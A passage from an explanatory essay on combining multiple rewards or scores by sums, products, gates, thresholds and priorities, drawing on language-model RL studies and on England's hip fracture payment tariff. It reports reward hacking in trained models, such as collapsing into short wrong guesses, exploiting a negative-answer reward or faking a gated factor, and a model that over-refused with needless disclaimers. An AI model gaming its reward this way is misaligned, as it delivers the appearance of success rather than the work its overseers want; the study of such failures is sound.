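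The collapse can also come late in training. In a 30-billion-parameter model, adding the negative-answer reward barely affected accuracy for most of the run, so a check halfway through would not have revealed the problem. By the end, accuracy had fallen to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for training on correctness alone.

### What a product does instead

A product gives no reward for a single success, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues don't work out the product case, but their formula covers it. The difference in brackets becomes zero, so guessing and reasoning have the same expected score, η. In the example above, both get 0.1, although reasoning produces a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10% of the time.

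If η is zero, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. If η is above zero, guessing and reasoning have the same distribution of scores. Li and colleagues prove for a similar case that whichever behaviour is more common at the start takes over. A product would therefore keep a model reasoning if it reasons more often than it guesses at the start, but wouldn't correct one that mostly guesses.

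Even when joint success is possible, it may be too rare to learn from. Suppose efficiency, ethics and stability are each pass or fail, and an untrained agent passes each one 10% of the time, independently. Only one attempt in 1,000 has a product above zero, so a group of eight attempts contains one 0.8% of the time. At least one of the eight passes something 92% of the time, so the sum almost always gives the algorithm differences to learn from. This problem mostly affects pass-or-fail factors and exact zeros. If the factors are graded and positive, even tiny products differ from each other, and GRPO scales up the differences.

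Li and colleagues in effect tested a product. One of their rules uses the smaller of the two rewards, which equals the product of the two when each is 0 or 1. The table shows pass@4 at the end of training.

| Model and auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Sum | Product | Li and colleagues' gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
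| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative answer | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.935 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answer | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 0.936 |

The product was clearly better than the sum in two of the six cases and about the same in the other four. With the brevity reward, both Qwen models again ended up making nine-token guesses. Qwen3-4B's guesses were right 20.5% of the time, so guessing had an average product of 0.205, while reasoning for more than 200 tokens always scored zero.

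Training on the product led to a lower product than training the same model with the gate, after which its answers were both short and right 33.2% of the time. This is probably because the model trained on the product settled on guessing before it had learned to reason briefly, and after that its groups of answers contained almost no brief reasoning to reinforce.

The negative-answer reward fails differently. When the right answer to a question is positive, every response has a product of zero, so training on that question doesn't discourage negative answers. Only the 5% of questions with negative answers affect the model, and a model that always answers with a negative number does well on those.

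The product did better when Li and colleagues trained the Llama models to be brief, with a limit of 128 tokens. Accuracy ended between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 for training on correctness alone. Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them made the smaller Llama model collapse into guessing, but not the larger one. Before training, the Llama models answered about half of their questions correctly on a single attempt, while the Qwen models answered 5% to 7% of theirs correctly. The Llama models therefore probably gave short, correct answers much more often from the start, which gave the product something to reinforce.

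### A gate is a product with one floor

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a gate, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. With c for correctness and b for brevity, the reward is

c × (1 + λb)/(1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much brevity matters. In most of their experiments λ is 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. They prove that in their model the gate makes reasoning take over from any starting point, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above zero.

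The gate multiplies correctness, which can fall to zero, by a brevity factor with a floor of 1/(1 + λ). As λ increases, the floor falls towards zero and the gate approaches the plain product. The next table shows why it matters which factors have a floor.

| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both | What takes over in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Guessing |
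| Plain product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Whichever is more common at the start |
| Product, floor of 0.1 under both factors | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Guessing |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Reasoning |

The first and last rows are Li and colleagues' theorems, and the middle two follow from their model. The third row shows the risk of replacing zeros with a small number. If both factors have a minimum above zero, however small, one success earns more than none, so the theorem applies again and guessing comes to dominate.

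The exact floor under the brevity reward matters less. Li and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, giving floors from 0.8 down to 0.2. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 when training on correctness alone and 0.119 when training on the sum. With λ = 1, the gate shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by 44%, so the brevity reward still had an effect.

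A designer who uses a gate has to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and choose the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards strange behaviour, such as answering every question with the same number. The method chose correctness every time, and the auxiliary rewards changed the model between 2.8 and 23 times as much. But they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. A designer who already knows that ethics matters most can put it first without running this test.

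With ethics first and λ = 1 for the other two factors, the score would be ethics × (1 + efficiency + stability)/3. Option A, with 0.6 on everything, would get 0.44, and option B, which is efficient but abusive, would get only 0.048. But option C, which is efficient and ethical but has no stability, would rank first with 0.57. The gate protects only the first factor, and it doesn't stop the model from faking that factor.

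### Changing the weights during training

Another remedy is to keep adding the rewards together but change their weights during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths questions with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, correct formatting and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the model learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

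Their method calculates three signals for each reward. The first is high if the reward's average is below that of the others, the second if the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and the third if it has stopped improving or is getting worse. Multiplying the signals gives the reward's priority, and each reward is weighted in proportion to its priority. A reward that is high and stable therefore loses weight to one that lags.

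The next table gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three sets of maths questions. The last column is the product of the three scores after dividing each by 100.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 0.08 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 0.33 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 0.30 |

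Fixed weights made the model much worse at maths, and adaptive weights made it better. Yet both the average and the product of the three scores favour fixed weights, so anyone choosing by either number would pick the model that gets fewer questions right. Multiplying the scores within each answer might reverse this ranking. Yuan and colleagues explain that long attempts at hard questions often hit the length limit, so the model loses both its format and its length reward. Such answers are probably also wrong, so many of the adaptive model's failures would fall on the same answers.

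The training algorithm made a large difference too. With fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO but 54.3 under PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. A version of GRPO that scales each reward separately reached 52.5. Adaptive weights improved accuracy under all three algorithms, but by only 3.5 points under PPO, compared with 23 under GRPO. Fixed weights may therefore be less harmful than the GRPO results suggest.

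How much adaptive weights helped also depended on the rewards. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations, the model scored 37.4 for correctness with fixed weights and 65.7 with adaptive ones. When they rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, adaptive weights raised each model's average score by less than a point.

Adaptive weights somewhat resemble a product, in which a small gain in a factor also counts for more when that factor is low. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that only gives more weight to lower-scoring rewards. The simpler method's accuracy was 43.5, better than with fixed weights but below the untrained model's. Adding the three signals that set the weights in their own method, instead of multiplying them, lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 57.6. This result supports multiplying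 those signals, but it doesn't test multiplying the rewards themselves.

Giving more weight to lagging rewards can correct an imbalance between useful rewards, but this method doesn't check whether a reward is useful. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time and correct answers about 5% of the time, so the method would probably start by giving more weight to negative answers.

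*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a weighted sum of correlated rewards again leads to double counting, because the sum includes their shared variation once for each reward that contains it. The paper's correction raised some training rewards, but accuracy on new questions was no better than with a simpler method. The correction can also give a reward a negative weight, in which case training lowers that reward.

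### The log-sigmoid sum

Some developers add rewards in a way that amounts to multiplying probabilities. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a common type of reward model, in which the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second. That probability is σ(r − r′), where r and r′ are the scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function.

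They count an answer as good on some property if people would prefer it to a reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference is a reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is a score that only about 15% of the model's own answers exceed. With two properties, the combined reward is

log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂),

where ref₁ and ref₂ are the scores of the references. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on one property. If people's judgements of the two properties are independent for any given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both.

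Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw scores both sum to about 4.39, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.446, so the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced answer. This sum also limits the reward for improving a property that is already excellent. Raising one probability from 99% to 99.9% can make an answer about ten times as likely after training on raw scores, but only about 1% more likely after training on the transformed ones.

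Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour, and tried several strengths of this penalty. At every strength, training on the log-sigmoid sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training on the raw sum did, according to a separate evaluator model. Training on the raw sum usually made the model worse on one of the two.

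Li and colleagues also tried a log-sigmoid sum, and it collapsed just as the plain sum did. With pass-or-fail rewards, each success adds the same amount to the total, so the two formulas are equivalent under GRPO. A plain product gives no credit for a single success, and taking the logarithm had restored that credit. But this was a poor test of Wang and colleagues' method, which they designed for graded rewards and for training with a penalty on moving too far from the original model.

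Training maximises expected reward, so a model trained on a product may also learn to take different gambles from one trained on the product's logarithm. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) gives an example in which rewards multiply over successive steps and the two objectives favour different actions.

### The Inada transformation

The transformation that Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, that is worth a huge amount to someone who has none and almost nothing extra to someone who has plenty. For a reward r and a threshold τ, the transformed reward is

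- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ;
- [(r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1]/(1 − γ) if r is above τ, or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1.

A larger β makes low rewards count for more, and a larger γ makes high rewards count for less.

They tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to an unchanged helpfulness reward. Below the threshold, losing one point of harmlessness lowers the total reward as much as losing two points of helpfulness, however harmful the answer already is. If the two rewards were multiplied instead, this trade-off rate would keep rising as harmlessness approached zero. The transformation also violates the Inada condition it seems most suited to, because an extra point of harmlessness never adds more than 2 to the transformed reward.

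The transformed model had a win rate of 0.75 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness against a model trained on the plain sum. These rates exclude ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The transformed model was more harmless in about 34% of all comparisons and less harmless in about 11%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a harmlessness win rate of 0.61.

Another language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged all the comparisons. It belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it may share some of their blind spots. Still, the examples suggest a real improvement. When asked which things besides food make up a culture, the plain-sum model gave no ideas and added a disclaimer that it wasn't a doctor, while the transformed model discussed community, religion and family.

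The results were sensitive to β. Lowering it from 2 to 1 gave harms their ordinary weight but still reduced the credit for very harmless answers. The win rate on harmlessness rose to 0.88, but 82% of those comparisons were ties, and the win rate on helpfulness fell to 0.07 because the model often avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their parameter values by testing several combinations on other questions from the same dataset, so a different model or dataset might need different values.

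### Other comparisons and robots

Direct comparisons of multiplied and added rewards are hard to find. Apart from Li and colleagues' experiments, there is one in *Self-Harmony* (2025), which combines a reward for solving maths problems with penalties for bad formatting and a lack of diversity. The comparison matches the weights in the sum to the size of the penalties in the product. The product improved slightly faster at the start, but the two versions performed about equally well by the end. The paper says multiplication performs better, but this result only weakly supports that claim.

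Robot designers use both sums and products. *PROMO* (2026) trains four-legged robots on a weighted sum of scores for following commands, stability and efficiency. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a score for the position of a robot's base by one for the pose of its arm. Far from the target, almost all of the incentive is to move the base closer. Once the base is close enough, its score stops rising, and the incentive shifts to the arm. The robot therefore learns to approach the target before reaching for it, without a separate rule for when to switch.

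The lunar robot's reward also shows how multiplication can make a safety rule backfire. When the robot breaks a constraint, the formula multiplies its whole reward by a number below 1. If the reward included a penalty for wasting power, that penalty would shrink too. A robot with a total of −2 could then raise it to −1 by breaking a constraint that halves the reward. To prevent this, the designers made every term in the reward zero or positive.

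## Thresholds, minimums and priorities in place of a product

A designer can protect ethics without multiplying scores. For example, a city could refuse to hire any provider with an ethics score below 0.5, or judge every provider by its lowest score. The table applies several such rules to the original three options, A = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), B = (1.0, 0.05, 0.9) and C = (0.9, 0.9, 0), again in the order efficiency, ethics, stability.

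| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0 | A |
| Ethics of at least 0.5, then the average of the other two | 0.60 | Rejected | 0.45 | A |
| Lowest factor alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | A |
| Strict priority (ethics first, the others only to break ties) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 | C |
| Mean with a penalty for imbalance | 0.600 | 0.371 | 0.300 | A |
| Factors reported separately | – | – | – | None |

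### A required minimum on ethics

A threshold rules out any option that scores below it, while a product only penalizes the low score. A minimum of 0.5 rejects option B however efficient it is. It also rejects option D, at (1.0, 0.22, 1.0), which beat A when the scores were multiplied.

The choice of threshold can decide the winner, though. If it is 0.05 or lower, B qualifies and comes first, because its other two factors average 0.95. Above 0.05 and up to 0.6, A wins. Above 0.6 and up to 0.9, only C qualifies, so the city would have to hire a provider with no stability. Above 0.9, nobody qualifies. A second threshold, for stability, would exclude C, but a city that sets high thresholds may then have no providers left.

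A threshold ignores how far a provider is above or below it. If the threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.5 and 1 count the same, so a provider has no reason to do better than 0.5, and one that can't reach 0.5 has no reason to improve from 0.1 to 0.4. Small measurement errors also matter a lot near the threshold. If a provider's true ethics score is 0.45 and inspectors are equally likely to read it 0.05 too high or too low, it passes half the time.

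But a provider already above the threshold gains nothing by faking a higher ethics score, whereas it would gain under a product.

### The lowest factor, and strict priority

If providers are judged by their lowest factor, a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. But no other score affects the result, so A ties with (0.6, 1, 1), and a provider at (1, 0.6, 1) could let its other two scores fall to 0.6 without losing anything. The rule also treats 0.6 for ethics as exactly as bad as 0.6 for efficiency. If inspectors assigned different numbers to the same levels of ethics, a different factor might become the lowest.

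Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares providers on ethics first and uses the other factors only to break ties. No gain in those factors can make up for even a small loss in ethics. C therefore beats both A and a provider scoring (1.0, 0.89, 1.0), which is almost as ethical as C and perfect in every other way.

If inspectors record ethics to three decimal places, ties are rare, so the other factors seldom affect the ranking. Measurement error then determines the order of equally ethical providers, and a provider that fakes a tiny improvement in ethics can overtake a rival that is much better on the other factors. Rounding ethics scores to a few broad levels produces more ties but recreates the problem of thresholds, because a provider just below the next level gains a lot from a small increase.

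### A mean with a penalty for imbalance

The Mazziotta–Pareto index, from the two Italian statisticians whose regional data appeared earlier, subtracts a penalty from the ordinary average. If M is the mean of an option's factors and S is their standard deviation, the index is

M − S × (S/M) = M − S²/M.

For B, M is 0.65 and S² is about 0.182, so the penalty is 0.279 and the index is 0.371. A has no penalty because its factors are equal. C gets 0.300 despite its zero, so it keeps some credit for being efficient and ethical. If the index measures something bad, such as poverty, the penalty is added instead of subtracted.

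The standard version uses the same rescaling as the regional data, centred on 100. An adjusted version uses fixed bounds, so scores from different years can be compared. When an option's factors are close together, the penalty is about twice that of the geometric mean. In Campania, the most unbalanced region, the penalty would be roughly 0.6 points instead of 0.3, which is still very small.

Under the index, a low factor never rules a provider out, since a high enough average can outweigh the penalty. The index also doesn't show which factor is low. And if someone applies the formula directly to factors between 0 and 1, an improvement can lower the score. A provider with 0.5 for efficiency and 0.1 for each of the other two factors scores 0.081, but if it doubles its efficiency to 1.0, its score falls to −0.05. It could then raise its score by reporting only half of its efficiency. This can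 happen only when one factor is more than one and a half times the provider's own average, which is unlikely on the scale centred on 100.

### Reporting the factors separately

A city could also publish the three factors and let readers choose. This discards the least information, and readers can still rule out any option that another one matches or beats on every factor. But A, B and C each beat the other two on some factor, so readers can't rule out any of them. Providers can also advertise whichever figure makes them look best. If the city pays providers according to their results, it has to combine the figures somehow, even if it never writes the formula down.

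### How the rules change spending

The provider in the earlier example has €90,000 to spend, and each €1,000 buys two points of efficiency, two points of stability or one point of real ethics. The table shows how it would spend the money under each rule if it couldn't fake anything. Under the threshold rule, the city multiplies efficiency by stability once ethics reaches 0.5.

| Rule | Spending on efficiency, ethics, stability | Resulting factors |
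|---|---|---|
| Product | €30,000, €30,000, €30,000 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.60) |
| Mean with a penalty | €27,000, €36,000, €27,000 | (0.54, 0.36, 0.54) |
| Lowest factor | €22,500, €45,000, €22,500 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) |
| Ethics of at least 0.5 | €20,000, €50,000, €20,000 | (0.40, 0.50, 0.40) |
| Strict priority | €0, €90,000, €0 | (0, 0.90, 0) |

The product leads to the least spending on ethics, since it ignores prices. The threshold leads the provider to reach exactly 0.5 and stop.

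None of these rules distinguishes real ethics from coached questionnaire answers. If coaching still costs €1,000 for three points, the provider will coach under every rule in the table and spend nothing on real ethics. Meeting the threshold through coaching would cost it about €16,700.

### All-or-none scores in medical care

Hospitals provide a test of such rules with real incentives. An all-or-none score counts a patient as well treated only if staff carried out every required step. If each step is scored 1 when done and 0 when not, the product for a patient is 1 if staff did every step and 0 otherwise. A hospital's score is the average of these products over its patients.

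All-or-none scores can be much lower than the rates for single steps. If there are five independent steps and staff do each one 90% of the time, 59% of patients (0.9⁵) get all five. If the steps aren't independent, as with the care visits earlier, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Adding steps lowers the score further, to 39% for nine independent steps at 90%. Hospitals' scores therefore can't be compared if they are based on lists of different lengths.

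Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick argued for all-or-none scoring in 2006, saying that it reflects what patients want, which is all of the care they need, and shows improvement more clearly. In the example, raising each step from 90% to 95% raises the average by five points but the all-or-none score by 18, from 59% to 77%. In *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006), a reply to critics, they stressed the reliability of the whole system and wrote that "trying harder is not the answer". Bundling the measures makes flaws in the system easier to see and, in their view, places responsibility on the organisations that should be supporting doctors and nurses.

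One objection to all-or-none scoring is that it ignores partial success. A hospital that misses one step out of five for every patient scores 0%, while a hospital that treats 30% of its patients fully and does nothing for the rest scores 30%. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) contrast all-or-none scoring with a weighted average, which gives partial credit and lets researchers identify especially poor performers. With equal weights, the average would be 80% for the first hospital and 30% for the second.

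Another objection is that the score gives minor and vital steps equal weight. Forgetting a memory test lowers a hospital's score as much as operating too late, so a hospital paid according to its score has a reason to fix whichever problem is cheaper to fix.

### England's hip fracture tariff

Since April 2010, England's National Health Service has paid hospitals extra for treating hip fractures according to a list of best practices. The list includes surgery within 36 hours, an assessment by a geriatrician (a specialist in the care of older people) and steps to prevent further falls. A hospital gets the bonus only for patients whose care meets every criterion. The bonus was £445 per patient in the first year, £890 in the second and £1,335 in the third, or about 20% of the base payment.

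Grašič, Villaseñor and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling*, use a simple model to show what such a payment can do. Suppose a funder pays either £50 for each of two steps or £100 only if the hospital does both. If the steps cost a hospital £30 and £60, it does only the first under separate payments but does both under the bundled payment, since £90 is less than £100. If the second step costs £80 instead, the hospital still does the first under separate payments but does neither under the bundled one. Bundling therefore leads some hospitals to do all the steps and others to do none.

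Grašič and colleagues compared England with Wales, which follows the same clinical guidelines and reports to the same audit but pays no bonus. They used records of 286,265 patients treated between April 2008 and March 2015. The share of English patients whose care met all the criteria rose from 1% in the year before the tariff to 67% in 2014/15, while the Welsh share never exceeded 6%. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they estimate that the tariff raised the English share by an average of 52.5 percentage points. The estimated effect grew from 26.6 points in the first year to 60.6 points from the third year on.

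The tariff's effect varied widely from step to step. It raised the rate of care shared by a surgeon and a geriatrician by 56 points and the rate of surgery within 36 hours by 13 points, but had no clear effect on fall prevention or on memory tests before surgery. Patients received about two more steps on average.

These figures come from records that hospitals submit themselves, and the same records determine whether they get the bonus. Recorded joint care in England rose from 5% to 74% in a single year, and some of that increase may reflect better record-keeping. The comparison also can't separate the effect of bundling from the effect of the money, because Wales had neither. Grašič and colleagues attribute English hospitals' improvement in all areas to the bundle. This is plausible, but nobody paid a comparison group of hospitals the same total through separate payments for each step.

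The Welsh figures show that an all-or-none score can fall even when most of the steps it covers improve. Between 2010/11 and 2014/15, Welsh hospitals improved on seven of the eight steps in the data. For example, rehabilitation led by a geriatrician rose from 76% to 89% of patients, and fall prevention rose from 57% to 68%. Yet the share of patients who received every step fell from 6% to 1%. The official list grew by one recorded step, but Welsh hospitals performed that step for 92% of patients by the end, so it explains little of the fall. The main obstacle was joint care, which only 22% of patients received.

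In England in 2014/15, multiplying the rates for the eight steps gives 61%, but 67% of patients actually had all eight. The steps were therefore not quite independent, and missed steps tended to fall on the same patients.

### Giving up after a missed step

Once a hospital misses one step for a patient, it can't earn the bonus for that patient, so it has no financial reason to complete the others. Grašič and colleagues looked for signs that English hospitals gave up on the remaining steps. Patients who had missed a step before surgery were less likely to get all the steps after it, by about 12 points in England and 14 in Wales. If losing the bonus had discouraged English hospitals, their drop should have been larger than the Welsh one. It was slightly smaller, but the difference is within the margin of error of about six points either way.

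This is reassuring, but it concerns steps that were probably routine by then. The result might be different for decisions about a scarce resource. If one operating theatre is free and two patients are waiting, one for 35 hours and the other for 37, the hospital can earn a bonus only by operating on the patient who has waited less.

### Did patients live longer?

The evidence on deaths is more mixed than the evidence on steps. The University of Oxford's *Excellence payments to hospitals improve hip fracture care* describes a comparison of more than a million English patients with 116,594 patients in Scotland, which didn't have the tariff. Deaths within 30 days followed the same trend in both countries before 2010, but fell much more in England afterwards. According to Grašič and colleagues, the difference was 1.7 percentage points.

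In *Learning from England's Best Practice Tariff*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues compared England with the United States, using Medicare records of 3.2 million admissions. They found that 30-day mortality fell by 2.2 percentage points more in England. They attribute 1.6 points to the payments and 0.7 to a national audit of hip fracture care that England launched in 2007. They also claim that the programme prevented 4,881 deaths within 30 days each year, which looks much too high. Their data include about 47,000 English patients a year, so even the full 2.6-point fall in England's mortality would amount to about 1,200 deaths a year.

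A comparison within England is less favourable. *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs* (O'Neill, Kreif and colleagues, 2020) compares 62 hospital trusts that received payments in the tariff's first year with 49 that received none. The usual method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tariff, but their death rates were already following different trends before it began. O'Neill and colleagues therefore preferred a method that predicts how each participating trust would have done without the tariff, based on its own past and on the trusts that didn't take part. By that method, the tariff raised the share of patients who had surgery within 48 hours by 5.9 percentage points. The estimated fall in 30-day mortality, 0.6 percentage points, was not statistically significant, and they conclude that "we cannot be confident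 that best practice tariffs were effective".

These results may be compatible. O'Neill and colleagues had data for only the first four quarters, when the bonus was smallest and about a third of English patients received the full list. A larger effect could have developed later. But comparisons between whole countries also reflect anything else that changed in England after 2010, so the estimates of 1.6 and 1.7 points are less certain than one would expect from such huge samples.

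### Some steps matter more than others

In *Does performance-based remuneration improve outcomes in the treatment of hip fracture?* (2021), Griffin, Achten and colleagues tested the objection about minor and vital steps. They followed 8,673 patients at 20 hospitals and measured quality of life four months after the fracture, on a scale where death counts as 0. A difference of 0.05 to 0.075 is considered large enough to matter to patients.

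Patients whose care met all seven criteria then in force scored only 0.016 higher than the rest, after adjustment for age, sex and earlier health. Some individual steps were associated with larger differences: 0.051 for an assessment of bone health and the risk of falls, 0.034 for joint care and 0.025 for cognitive tests. The difference for surgery within 36 hours was 0.010, which could easily be due to chance. Yet late surgery strongly affects the all-or-none score, since 47% of the patients who failed it had waited more than 36 hours.

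Timely surgery may matter for survival instead. It was the only step linked to fewer deaths after adjustment, with 29% lower odds of dying within four months. But doctors sometimes delay an operation to stabilise a patient who is too ill for surgery, and one in five patients delayed for medical reasons died. Griffin and colleagues think that these patients' existing illness may explain much of the difference in survival. An all-or-none score counts a sensible delay as a failure, and a tariff based on it gives hospitals a reason to operate too soon.

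All of these hospitals were paid under the same tariff, so the study is better evidence of which steps are associated with better recovery than of whether paying for them works.

### Leaving patients out of the count

The clearest concerns about gaming involve family doctors, whose targets are not all-or-none. The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, pays them for each target separately, according to the share of eligible patients for whom they meet it. Doctors may exclude patients when calculating that share, which is called exception reporting. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* lists legitimate reasons for excluding a patient, such as terminal illness or ignoring three invitations to attend.

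Doctors could exclude the patients for whom they missed the target, much as B could move mistreated patients to a subcontractor's books. Excluding eight such patients out of 100 can raise a practice's rate from 70% to 76%. In *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, the median exclusion rate after the first year was below 6%. For the annual review of patients with dementia, a typical practice excluded around 8%, according to *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions*. There was no limit on the number of exclusions. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness.

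*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that several of them noted gaming. Patients who were older or poorer, or who had several illnesses, were slightly more likely to be excluded, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. That pattern alone doesn't prove that doctors cheated, because terminal illness is a valid reason to exclude a patient. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* points out that an exclusion can reflect either good care or gaming, and that the exclusion rate alone doesn't show which.

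This evidence doesn't apply directly to the hip fracture tariff. The tariff pays a fixed amount for each patient who gets every step, so leaving a patient out of the count earns the hospital nothing. If the government paid hospitals by the percentage of patients who got every step, hospitals would have the same reason to exclude difficult cases as general practices have.

### Harmlessness before helpfulness

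Developers of language models have also begun to replace weighted sums with priorities. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, call their aim priority alignment: a model must reach a set threshold on a primary goal, such as harmlessness, before a secondary goal, such as helpfulness, counts. They have in mind questions about self-harm, for example, where even a slightly more harmful answer may be unacceptable but a bare refusal also fails the person asking. If Gₐ measures harm and G_b measures unhelpfulness, the aim is to

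minimise G_b, subject to Gₐ ≤ Gₐ*,

where Gₐ* is the most harm that the developers will accept.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so Huang and colleagues approximate it with training examples that the model produces itself. The model writes several answers to each question, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved answer. Huang and colleagues keep the question only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores and the scores don't vary too much. They then train the model on pairs of answers to prefer the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless.

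The threshold has become a strict priority, because the more harmless answer always wins, however safe both answers already are. The scores are also still added together, because a pair counts for more in training when the two answers' total scores are further apart. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 for both, their totals are equal. The pair then has no influence on training, even though a priority rule is meant to settle exactly this kind of conflict.

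The method worked well on questions similar to those used in training. With GPT-4o, another language model, as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. Merging separately trained models, with 90% of the weight on harmlessness, gave the same harmlessness score but a helpfulness score of only 6.17.

A variant of the method with a different training formula scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness. This variant would rank first under strict priority for harmlessness, although it scores only 0.06 points higher than the main version on harmlessness and 1.34 points lower on helpfulness. The main version would rank first under a harmlessness threshold of 9.9 or under the product of the two scores.

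Huang and colleagues also tested the trained Llama model on two sets of questions not used in training. Both scores rose on one set, but on the other, WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harmlessness threshold. With a threshold of 8, both models qualify and the original is more helpful, but with a threshold of 9, only the trained model qualifies.

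## How to test a multiplied score

Choices such as where to put a threshold or a floor can determine which option wins. A designer can check most of them with a spreadsheet before using the score to pay people or train programs. It is harder to find out what happens once people or programs try to raise the score, because that requires a measure of the goal that isn't part of the score.

### Change the units and the zero points

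The simplest test is to multiply every value of one factor by a constant and check whether the ranking of the products changes. The designer then moves the factor's zero point and checks again. If the factor only ranks things in order, as most ethics ratings do, the designer should also try other numberings that keep that order. The score fails if an equally legitimate scale changes a result that matters, such as which provider gets the contract.

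Changing the units never reorders A, B and C, whose products are 0.216, 0.045 and 0, but moving a zero can. If the city extends the ethics scale downwards, as in the earlier example, B overtakes A once conduct that used to score 0 scores more than 0.24. If the city extends the stability scale instead, C overtakes B when the old zero becomes 0.056, and overtakes A when it becomes 0.32. Anyone relying on A's lead over B therefore needs a reason to think that the worst conduct on the present ethics scale is close to the worst possible.

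### Ask people to defend the trade-offs

The next test is to tabulate the trade-off rates at a few typical and extreme options. Most people find it hard to judge a rate such as "20 points of efficiency per point of ethics", so it also helps to list options that the formula ranks as equal.

| Efficiency | Ethics | Stability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
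| 1.0 | 0.216 | 1.0 | 0.216 |
| 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.216 |

The designer can describe these four providers in words to patients, carers and officials, and ask which they would rather have. If nearly everyone prefers the first provider to the third, the score fails.

Their answers can also suggest better exponents. Suppose they say that a provider with perfect efficiency and a stability of 0.6 is only as good as A if its ethics score is at least 0.5, instead of 0.36. The exponent b on ethics must then satisfy 0.5ᵇ = 0.6 × 0.6ᵇ, so b = 2.8. With that exponent, a provider with perfect efficiency and stability would match A at an ethics score of 0.42. If people insist on 0.5 in this case too, their views don't fit a product with fixed exponents, and the designer should consider a required minimum instead.

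We don't need a survey to see that Option C fails this test. Its ethics score could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 without lowering its overall score, and nobody is likely to defend that.

### Vary the floor and the exponent

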